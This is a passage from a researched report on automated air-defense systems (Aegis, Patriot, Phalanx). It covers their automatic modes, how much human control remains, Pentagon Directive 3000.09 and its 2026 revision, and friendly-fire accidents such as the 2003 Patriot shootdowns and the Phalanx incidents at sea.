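At 20 km two small objects separate from the aircraft and fall toward the battery. If the crew takes them for bombs, it can fire under all three settings, because it is now defending itself.

If the aircraft was an enemy bomber, weapons free would have let the crew fire two minutes and fifty-four seconds earlier than self-defense did. But it may have been an allied jet with a dead transponder, taking a shortcut home and dropping its empty fuel tanks. Under weapons free, the crew would have killed the jet's pilot in the first minute. Weapons tight and weapons hold would have given people about three minutes to identify the jet, but if they had failed, the crew could still have mistaken the falling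 tanks for an attack and killed him in self-defense.

### Losing contact, and stopping

When a battery loses all contact with higher headquarters, it enters what the US Army calls autonomous operation. The term long predates the debate about autonomous weapons and does not refer to automatic fire. The battery commander takes over the decision to engage, but remains bound by the rules of engagement and by the last status he received, unless his written orders specify a different status for this situation.

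Unlike Eisenhower's generals, he gains no new right when he loses contact. He makes more decisions himself, but the permitted targets stay the same. This is also stricter than the American rules of 1957, under which a local anti-aircraft commander who was cut off set the state of fire himself.

A battery that loses contact under weapons free keeps that permission while its information about friendly flights goes out of date, so it may fire on friendly aircraft. A careful planner will therefore write a stricter fallback into the orders, although this weakens the defense just when an enemy may have cut communications.

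Crews have to distinguish three similar phrases for ways of stopping. "Weapons hold" is a status that lasts until someone changes it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to destroy or divert interceptors already in the air. "Cease fire" is an order not to fire at a track but to keep following it, while missiles already in flight continue to the target.

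A commander who learns after launch that the target is an airliner needs to order "hold fire", which applies to missiles already in flight, because "cease fire" only stops new launches. An interceptor that averages 1 km/s takes 40 seconds to reach an aircraft 40 km away, and for most of that time a hold-fire order might still save the aircraft. The order can only work if the crew can stop the missile in flight. A crew can send a destruct command to a Patriot missile but has no control over a shoulder-fired Stinger after launch.

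### Aegis: rules entered beforehand

Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers and on the warships of several allies. Its main radar can follow more than a hundred tracks at once, too many for a crew to judge one by one in an attack. Officers therefore enter doctrine statements, rules that set in advance how the system treats tracks with given characteristics.

A doctrine statement has the form "if a track meets these conditions, do this". For example, using invented values, a statement might tell the system to engage any track that has no friendly label, flies below 30 m, moves faster than 250 m/s, is within 30 km and will pass within 2 km of the ship. A missile flying 5 m above the water at 300 m/s would meet every condition as it came over the horizon, at about 28 km, where a ship's radar can first see it. A patrol aircraft at 3,000 m would not, because it is too high.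 A friendly jet flying very low and fast toward the ship with a dead transponder would also meet every condition.

Statements that only raise an alarm or assign an identity to a track can matter as much as those that trigger firing. If one statement labels a track hostile and another engages hostile tracks in a certain area, the ship goes from detection to launch without anyone looking at the track, even though each statement seemed reasonable when an officer approved it.

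The sequence in an engagement is as follows:

1. The radar detects an object and starts a track.
2. The track receives an identity from IFF, from other ships and aircraft, from an operator or from a doctrine statement.
3. The computer compares the track with the statements that are active at the time.
4. It selects a weapon and works out when and where to fire.
5. Either a person orders the launch or, in the most automatic setting, the system launches by itself.
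6. The system checks whether the target is still flying and, if necessary, engages it again.

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) draws on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training center and describes four Aegis settings. In manual control, people carry out the engagement. In two intermediate settings, Semi-Auto and Auto SM (for Standard Missile), the system does more of the work, but a person must still decide to fire at the track. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires without further human action at any track that matches an active statement.

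P. W. Singer gives a different list in *Wired for War* (2009): semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic, and a "casualty" mode in which the system does whatever it calculates will save the ship. In automatic special, he writes, people set priorities among targets and the computer works out how to follow them. The lists may differ because the software varies between ships, or one of them may be imprecise. Both include at least one mode in which the ship can fire without a further human decision, and in both accounts the crew selects the mode.

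The crew can stop an automatic engagement in several ways. An operator can order the system to break off from one track, or deactivate the doctrine statement so that no further tracks trigger it. An officer can also turn a key, the fire inhibit switch, which blocks firing commands from reaching the weapons whatever the software is doing. The same key must be in the firing position before Auto-Special can launch anything, so full automation requires the crew both to activate a statement and to turn the key.

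A missile in flight is harder to stop. The older Standard missiles home in on the ship's radar beam as it reflects off the target, so the crew can make one miss by switching off the beam. The newer SM-6 has its own radar and can finish the engagement without the ship's beam.

### Patriot: one mode for missiles, another for aircraft

A Patriot battery has a single large radar, several launchers and a control van where two or three soldiers sit at the screens. When the radar detects a track, the software classifies it, mostly by speed and flight path, as a ballistic missile, an aircraft, a missile homing on the battery's radar or something else. For a ballistic missile, the software also predicts the point of impact, so the battery does not waste interceptors on one that will land in empty desert. The software ranks the remaining targets by how soon the battery must fire to stop them and picks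 a launcher.

In semi-automatic mode, the software presents the target, and the operator must press a button to engage it. In automatic mode, the software launches when the time comes unless the operator intervenes.

Crews can set the mode separately for ballistic missiles and aircraft, and they commonly use automatic for missiles and semi-automatic for aircraft because missiles leave less time to decide. A ballistic missile arriving at 1.5 km/s covers the last 100 km in 67 seconds, which is long enough for one operator to approve a shot. If five missiles arrive together, the operator has about 13 seconds for each, and the interceptors' flight takes up some of that time.

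Under this arrangement, the software's classification matters more than the operator's control over firing, because it determines whether a person must approve a shot or step in to prevent one. If the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the system will fire at it unless someone intervenes. This kind of misclassification was a factor in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

Automatic mode also changes what a weapons control status means. Under "weapons tight," a crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. In automatic mode, a battery under the same status fires at targets its software has labeled hostile, so a software score replaces the human judgment that the order assumed.

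### Phalanx: a gun that completes the whole cycle

Phalanx is a six-barreled 20 mm gun on its own mount, with a search radar and a tracking radar under a white dome. The US Navy began fitting it to ships in 1980 as a last defense against missiles that had got past everything else. Unlike Aegis and Patriot, it needs no other equipment to find its targets, and in automatic mode it goes through the whole cycle alone:

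1. The search radar sweeps the area around the ship for moving objects.
2. The computer asks of each object, in effect, whether it is coming closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether its path could bring it into the ship.
3. If the object passes these tests, the gun turns toward it and the tracking radar takes over.
4. The gun opens fire when the object comes within range.
5. The tracking radar follows the target and the stream of bullets at the same time, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the two together.
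6. When the radar no longer sees a threat, the gun stops and the search begins again.

Phalanx does not identify the object at any point in the cycle. It sends no IFF challenge, so a friendly helicopter or jet is safe only if its movement does not fit the gun's criteria for a target or if someone has switched the gun out of automatic mode.

The later versions fire 75 rounds a second and empty a full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds. The magazine's capacity is the only limit on firing that doesn't depend on someone on board paying attention.

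The captain decides whether to switch the gun on. In practice he often delegates that decision, within his standing orders, to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defense from the combat information center. The gun can be on standby, with its weapon inactive, or in a manual mode, where it does everything except fire until an operator presses the button. In automatic mode it fires without an operator's command. Operators can hold fire from control panels near the gun and in the combat center. A later version added a thermal camera that lets an operator aim manually at small boats and slow aircraft.

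### What a person can still do after switching on

| System | A shot outside the automatic mode requires | A shot in the automatic mode requires | Ways to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | An order to engage the track | An active doctrine statement and the key in the firing position | Break off, deactivate the statement, turn the key |
| Patriot | An operator's button for each target | Automatic mode for that class of target | Hold fire, return to semi-automatic |
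| Phalanx | An operator's button when the gun is ready | Automatic mode | Hold fire, switch to standby |

In all three systems, people decide before a target appears what kind of object the weapon should fire at and when it may do so. Once the target appears, they can only stop the shot.

Approving and vetoing give opposite results when the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, a distracted operator lets a missile through, while in automatic mode the same distraction lets the weapon fire at an aircraft he would have recognized.

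A veto also works only if the supervisor notices the engagement, realizes that it is wrong and acts before the weapon fires. Suppose Phalanx begins to follow a friendly jet at 5 km and opens fire at 2 km. At 230 m/s the jet covers that distance in 13 seconds, which might be enough for an officer who is watching the track and already doubts it. If the object were moving at 850 m/s, he would have 3.5 seconds. Before the engagement, he would have had hours, perhaps days, to question the speed limits and the decision to switch to automatic.

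Several people make those earlier decisions. Engineers build the tests into Phalanx, and officers on an Aegis ship approve the doctrine statements. A headquarters sets the status under which a Patriot battery operates, and a lieutenant may choose the mode. Each of them may have acted sensibly on what they knew without imagining the aircraft that eventually meets all the conditions.

Manuals and system descriptions show what designers built and what commanders ordered, but not what crews do after several nights of false alarms, whether they switch the automatic mode off once the threat has passed, or how often they leave it off because they distrust it. The frigate USS *Stark* had a Phalanx, which was designed to engage incoming missiles without waiting for a human decision, but it was in standby when an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles in May 1987 and killed 37 of her crew.

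### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on weapons that select their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. At a briefing, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

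The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons as Work does, by whether a person has selected the target. The person may select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a model of aircraft does not count as a specific group. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. By this standard, Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special are autonomous weapons.

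The 2012 definition used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against such weapons, noted that the revision dropped the word "human" and that the glossary defines an operator as a person. The change therefore did not alter the meaning.

The directive does not require a human in the loop to approve each attack, although many people believe it does and Pentagon officials have repeated the claim. In June 2026 one official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive defines autonomous weapons by the absence of that approval and then sets out how officials may authorize them. According to Lawfare, it bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny.

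The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what level is appropriate. In 2018 the American government told a United Nations meeting that the level can differ from weapon to weapon, and that human judgment need not mean manual control of each engagement. On that reading, a captain exercises judgment when he approves a doctrine statement and turns the key. The official's claim might be defensible if "in the loop" meant only this, but the phrase would no longer distinguish a weapon that waits for approval from one that does not.

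The Department of Defense also sets firmer requirements. Weapons must undergo a legal review and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to tell from the controls what the weapon will do and what they have to do themselves. They must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or prompt an operator for more input.

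These limits in the directive work like an expiry date on a delegation, but they apply to the weapon's design. The commander still chooses the hours and the area.

### The exemption for defensive systems

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

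Defensive systems of the kind described above do not need this approval if they meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it;
- it selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment;
- its purpose is local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", those that come too fast or in too great a number;
- it protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

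The second condition keeps such a weapon from selecting people as targets, but the weapon can still kill people, because a bomber counts as equipment even though it has a crew.

The first condition is weaker than it sounds, because the glossary requires only that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre and Horowitz warned of a supervisor who acts too late to stop the first wrong engagement and can stop only the next. Such a supervisor might still satisfy the condition, depending on how much damage the Pentagon considers unacceptable.

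The exemption in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered the static defense of manned installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms. The 2023 revision extended it to networked defense, where the weapon and the thing it protects are in different places, and added a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. A destroyer that shoots down a missile aimed at another ship now fits the wording more clearly than before. A Patriot battery defending a city fits less clearly, because a city is not a military installation.

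"Local defense" thus covers a wider area than it did, and a supervisor farther from the scene may know less about what is flying there. The argument from time pressure still holds, because a missile reaches a neighboring ship just as fast. But the person with the veto may no longer be aboard the threatened ship, and he may be watching for several ships at once.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements on testing, training, law and human judgment. Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx entered service decades before the directive, so its reviews came too late for their original designs. The exemption matters more for their successors and for old systems that engineers later modify. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the conditions of its exemption. They would need it, for example, to move a gun approved for ship defense ashore and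 use it to hunt for vehicles.

The senior review may have had little effect, at least up to 2019. A Pentagon spokesperson said that year that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, Breaking Defense reported. Either no program had met the conditions for a review or the deputy secretary had waived it, as the directive allows "in cases of urgent military need". The first explanation is quite plausible because of the exemption, since the automatic weapons in American service were mostly defensive.

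The directive also openly acknowledges a tradeoff between safety and military effectiveness. According to its glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets". This is the always/never dilemma in procurement terms, and the directive gives no number for what is acceptable.

### The revision ordered in 2026

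On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for a review every year and for AI systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", so a system whose supervisor has a veto would count as controllable.

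The deadline passed, and by the end of September the Pentagon had still not issued a new text, according to a Washington Post report that the Russian-language outlet RTVI summarized. Unless a revision has come out since, the 2023 directive remains in force.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and future systems as ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Air-defense crews have monitored automatic systems in this way since the 1980s, but against missiles and aircraft approaching something they were defending. Targeting doctrine also covers attacks on distant buildings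 and forces, where the argument that people have only seconds to act is usually much weaker.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That can be true only if "AI" excludes older rule-based systems such as Phalanx, which has done both for more than forty years. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a general lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes widening the term by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would be a smaller change for air defense than for other branches, because Aegis has always been mainly a system for deciding what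 to shoot at.

Congress may write some of the policy into law. The Senate's defense bill, as NOTUS describes it, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require it to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill uses the directive's phrase and, like the directive, does not define it. The reports could be more useful than that restriction, because outsiders now learn about failures mainly from accidents too serious to conceal.

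On 4 September 2026, the last day of a United Nations session on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American and Russian negotiators removed from a draft text a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to the Post's sources as summarized by RTVI. If the requirement had applied to defensive guns and to software as simple as theirs, no navy could have complied with it while using Phalanx in automatic mode.

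## Accidents with automatic modes: Patriot in 2003 and close-in guns at sea

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft returning from missions, killing three airmen. Each time, the system reported an incoming missile where there was none, but people also played a part in both shootdowns.

Most of what the investigators wrote is still secret. The public record consists of short official summaries, press reports and the writings of John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a later study of the accidents. These sources give mostly the same account of the Tornado's loss but differ on who or what fired at the F/A-18.

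### The Tornado

The first aircraft was Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

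So soldiers fired this shot, relying on a label from the software. The board found that they had obeyed the rules of engagement, which let them shoot at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. It is not publicly known whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The board called the battery "autonomous", but in the Army's old sense of operating without its headquarters.

The label was wrong because the programmed criteria were very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending toward a base behind the battery could fit them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

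Several other safeguards also failed. The coalition used two IFF codes: Mode 4, which was encrypted, and Mode 1, which was not. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to any challenge during the mission. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had reported no fault. The Patriot crew had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

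The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider air picture. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew with a full picture might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying as one of a pair. The article also reports that three minutes passed between the first classification and the aircraft's destruction, and that the battery was under weapons tight, the status that limits crews to firing at targets identified as hostile. This did not protect the airmen, because the missile classification made the Tornado count as hostile and the self-defense rule applied anyway.

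The two governments emphasized different causes. Officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failure of the aircraft's transponder and called the shot "perceived self-defense", according to the Pentagon news report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification, and listed the transponder among several contributory factors. Both descriptions are accurate. Contrary to early rumors, the board found that the navigator had not switched the IFF off and that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights for their return.

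McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analyzed the accident with a method that looks for missing controls instead of broken parts. The method suits this case because the transponder was the only equipment the board thought had broken. The IFF interrogator worked, the software applied its criteria correctly, the soldiers followed their drill, and the pilot flew the prescribed approach, but the planners of that approach had not accounted for where the Patriots were.

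### An American pilot fires on a Patriot

A day or two later, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a July 2003 report in Government Executive, says that the crew had left the system to operate automatically while they took cover, and that the radar had identified the F-16 as an enemy and targeted it.

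If that is right, nobody was supervising the battery. The automatic mode relies on a soldier at the screen who can stop a shot, so when the crew leaves the van, the system no longer has a human on the loop. The pilot was also defending himself against a machine's mistake, and he used an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that the crew who shot down the Tornado thought they saw. An unclassified summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, confirms that an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy system. The summary does not discuss the battery's mode, so that detail comes only from the press report.

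### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but not fire at it until somebody made a launcher ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the center that controlled several batteries. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the center marked the track as a missile, and seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and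 the troops the battery was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The center then ordered two missiles launched, and White was killed.

Hawley's account differs on the last step. He writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a similar sequence. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, spent the start of the war with the battery that fired, but he left before the shot and relied on unnamed sources for his account of it. They told him that the order to bring up the launchers led to "an automated launch of two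 missiles".

In both versions, the missiles would have stayed on their launchers if a person had not given an order. Central Command may have described the order to make the launchers ready as an order to launch because it had that effect. But the versions differ on whether the officer had decided to shoot at a missile, as in the Post's account, or believed he still had that decision to make, as in Hawley's. Hawley's version is more likely, because he had access to the investigators' reports and Riggs's sources support him.

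Hawley also disagrees with Central Command's conclusion that the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile. He says they were tracking no real object, and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radars. In his account, the small radar that the interceptor carried to find its target at the end of its flight was searching for a ballistic missile and picked up White's aircraft. If he is right, a perfect IFF reply might not have saved White, because the crew were not aiming at him.

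Interference would also make the second battery's report much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the two radars' errors might not be independent. Two radars of the same type, running similar software and possibly interfering with each other, could easily make the same mistake at the same time.

| | Tornado, 23 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the screen | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
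| Mode | Not public | Automatic for ballistic missiles, launchers on standby (Hawley) |
| Communications | Radio relay through another battery | Two batteries in contact with their center |
| Time available | About a minute to decide | Seconds |
| Human action | Crew launched | Center ordered launchers to ready (Hawley) or ordered a launch (the Post) |
| Dead | 2 | 1 |

Someone could still have stopped the missiles after launch. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so, and that he himself thought this unfair hindsight. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's investigators found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the command's public summary gave no details. A spokeswoman told the Post that nobody would be punished.

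The other F/A-18 narrowly escaped. Riggs's sources said that it also changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles farther south. That battery's officers had orders to launch, but because they were farther away, they had time to examine the track's flight data before firing, and they did so. A key on the console would have shown the crew near Karbala whether their target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but their interceptors launched before anyone could check.

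### More than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, or some 4,500 for every enemy missile, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 to 1. The board described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic", and thought this suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

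The ratio shows why a very accurate classifier could still be dangerous. Suppose that the system recognizes all nine missiles and that *p* is the chance of it labeling a friendly sortie as a missile at some point. The share of "missiles" on the screens that are really friendly is then

41,000*p* / (41,000*p* + 9)

| Chance of error per friendly sortie | Friendly aircraft labeled as missiles | Enemy missiles | Share of labels that are wrong |
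|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

About half of the missile symbols the crew saw would be friendly aircraft, even though the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile in only one sortie out of 4,000. A crew who knew only that the system is right about friendly aircraft 99.975 percent of the time would reasonably trust it.

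The third row matches the number of aircraft that Patriots shot down. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the Army's count for American batteries as eleven engagements, two of which (18 percent) killed friendly airmen. The record for the same war looks good when measured per sortie (one wrong shot in 20,500) but terrible when measured per engagement (two in eleven).

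Neither is precise. With only two accidents in eleven engagements, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Sorties are also a rough measure of exposure, because many flights never came near a Patriot while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but radar interference that produces one false missile may produce many at once.

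Wrong labels were also more common than wrong shots. Riggs reports that the day after White's death, the display of the battery that had killed him showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its center and had permission to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

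A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there would be no airliners or returning friendly jets. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast to carry out by hand. The Army believed that these engagements had gone well.

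The same error rate would matter much less in a different war. If an enemy fired 500 missiles while coalition aircraft flew 500 sorties, an error rate of one in 4,000 sorties would most likely produce no wrong labels, and a crew who stopped to question each track might let missiles through. Whether Patriot is accurate enough to run in automatic mode therefore depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. A battery commander may not know that number, especially if his communications equipment is on a ship.

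### What people knew before the war

Hawley found that, before the accidents, a series of Army tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but that later upgrades did not fully correct the problem and training did not cover it. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry criticized a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

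The Defense Science Board wrote that the Mode 4 IFF's poor performance in Iraq was no surprise, because it had also performed badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

There were also warnings in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in a Patriot command post in Kuwait when a screen showed an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. According to an internal Army briefing that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White had heard about the Tornado and wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

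Commanders had authorized the Patriot crews to fire at anything that met the criteria for a missile, at a time when some people in the Army knew that friendly aircraft could meet those criteria. Most of the lieutenants at the consoles did not know this. Nothing in the chain of command required people who learned of the problem to reconsider the permission.

### Taking back the authority

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing unless its controlling authority approved the particular engagement. It had operational control of large air-defense units such as Patriot, and Hawley writes that it now denied them any engagement authority of their own, even in self-defense.

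This was even stricter than weapons hold, which still lets a crew defend itself. It would have kept the crew that killed the Tornado's airmen from firing. It also left the batteries with little chance of stopping a ballistic missile, because there is often too little warning to send a request and get a reply. Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so nobody found out how much harm the new rule would have done. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

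Putting the launchers on standby kept the system from firing but left its automatic mode on. Anyone who took them off standby for some other reason also allowed the system to fire, and on Hawley's account this is what killed White. Withdrawing the authority was slower and cruder, but a crew could not undo it by accident.

The Army later built a proper barrier between readying the launchers and firing them. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Crews can then obey an order to ready the launchers without allowing them to fire by themselves.

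Other changes dealt with the remaining causes:

- An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003 recommended operating Patriot manually, and urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units".
- The Defense Science Board called for a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over the system's major actions.
- The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.
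- Patriot instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003, and to teach crews how to query a classification.

The last of these has had limited success. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened its training much, and that crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003 when events departed from the script. Any shift toward human approval also has a drawback. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with aircraft and missiles arriving at the same time, so crews would have more reason to question each label but less time to do it.

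### Phalanx: the ship behind the target

The Phalanx gun has been involved in at least three well-known accidents. In none of them did it mistake a ship for a missile.

On 10 October 1989, the American cargo ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone in an exercise off the East Coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship in the exercise, USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer. Phalanx checks whether a target still seems to threaten the ship, as the falling drone apparently did, but not what lies behind the target.

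The second accident took place in combat on 25 February 1991, when Iraqi crews fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down one missile, and the other fell into the sea. During the attack, *Missouri* launched chaff, metal-coated fibers meant to draw a missile's radar away from the ship. The frigate USS *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit *Missouri* but killed no one. The Pentagon recorded the incident in a later report on depleted uranium, which Phalanx ammunition then contained.

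Both ships were following sensible procedures. A ship under missile attack should launch chaff, and a nearby escort should have its close-in gun ready. The two procedures together caused the accident, and no officer aboard *Jarrett* could have stopped it in time unless he foresaw it. The gun fires 50 or more rounds a second, or about a hundred in the two seconds he might need to recognize a mistake and reach for a switch. He could have kept the gun from firing toward *Missouri* beforehand, but that would have left a gap in his own ship's defense.

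A person gave the order to fire in the third accident, though it is often described as a machine's error. On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was practicing west of Hawaii with an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target on a long cable. *Yūgiri*'s Phalanx hit the aircraft, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to open fire while the A-6 was still within its engagement range. He was relying on the gun to hit the target rather than the aircraft, but Phalanx cannot tell a friendly aircraft from a target.

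### *Stark* and *Gravely*

The worst loss involving a Phalanx occurred when the gun was on standby and did not fire. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War when an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at her. Both hit. The first failed to explode, but its burning fuel started a fire. The attack killed 37 sailors.

The crew had time to prepare, because they had known about the aircraft for most of an hour, at first from an American radar plane. But Iraqi pilots regularly flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and the United States did not regard Iraq as an enemy, so the officers on watch did not expect an attack. The rules of engagement already allowed the captain to defend his ship without asking permission if there was a clear sign of hostile intent. The Navy's investigators blamed the captain and his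 tactical action officer, who were both reprimanded and left the service.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but the missiles seem to have come from ahead, where the superstructure blocked the gun's field of fire, so the crew would also have had to turn the ship. And a captain who kept his Phalanx in automatic mode throughout a patrol of the Gulf in 1987 would have been running it near airliners, helicopters and neutral warships for months.

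By contrast, on 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* defended itself in the Red Sea, shooting down an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. American officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile and that the crew had used the Phalanx, for the first time in that campaign. At 300 m/s, a missile a mile away is a little over five seconds from the ship. The officials did not explain why the longer-range defenses had not stopped it, or which mode the gun was in. Automatic mode was more likely at that distance, but an operator who was ready to fire could also have done so in time.

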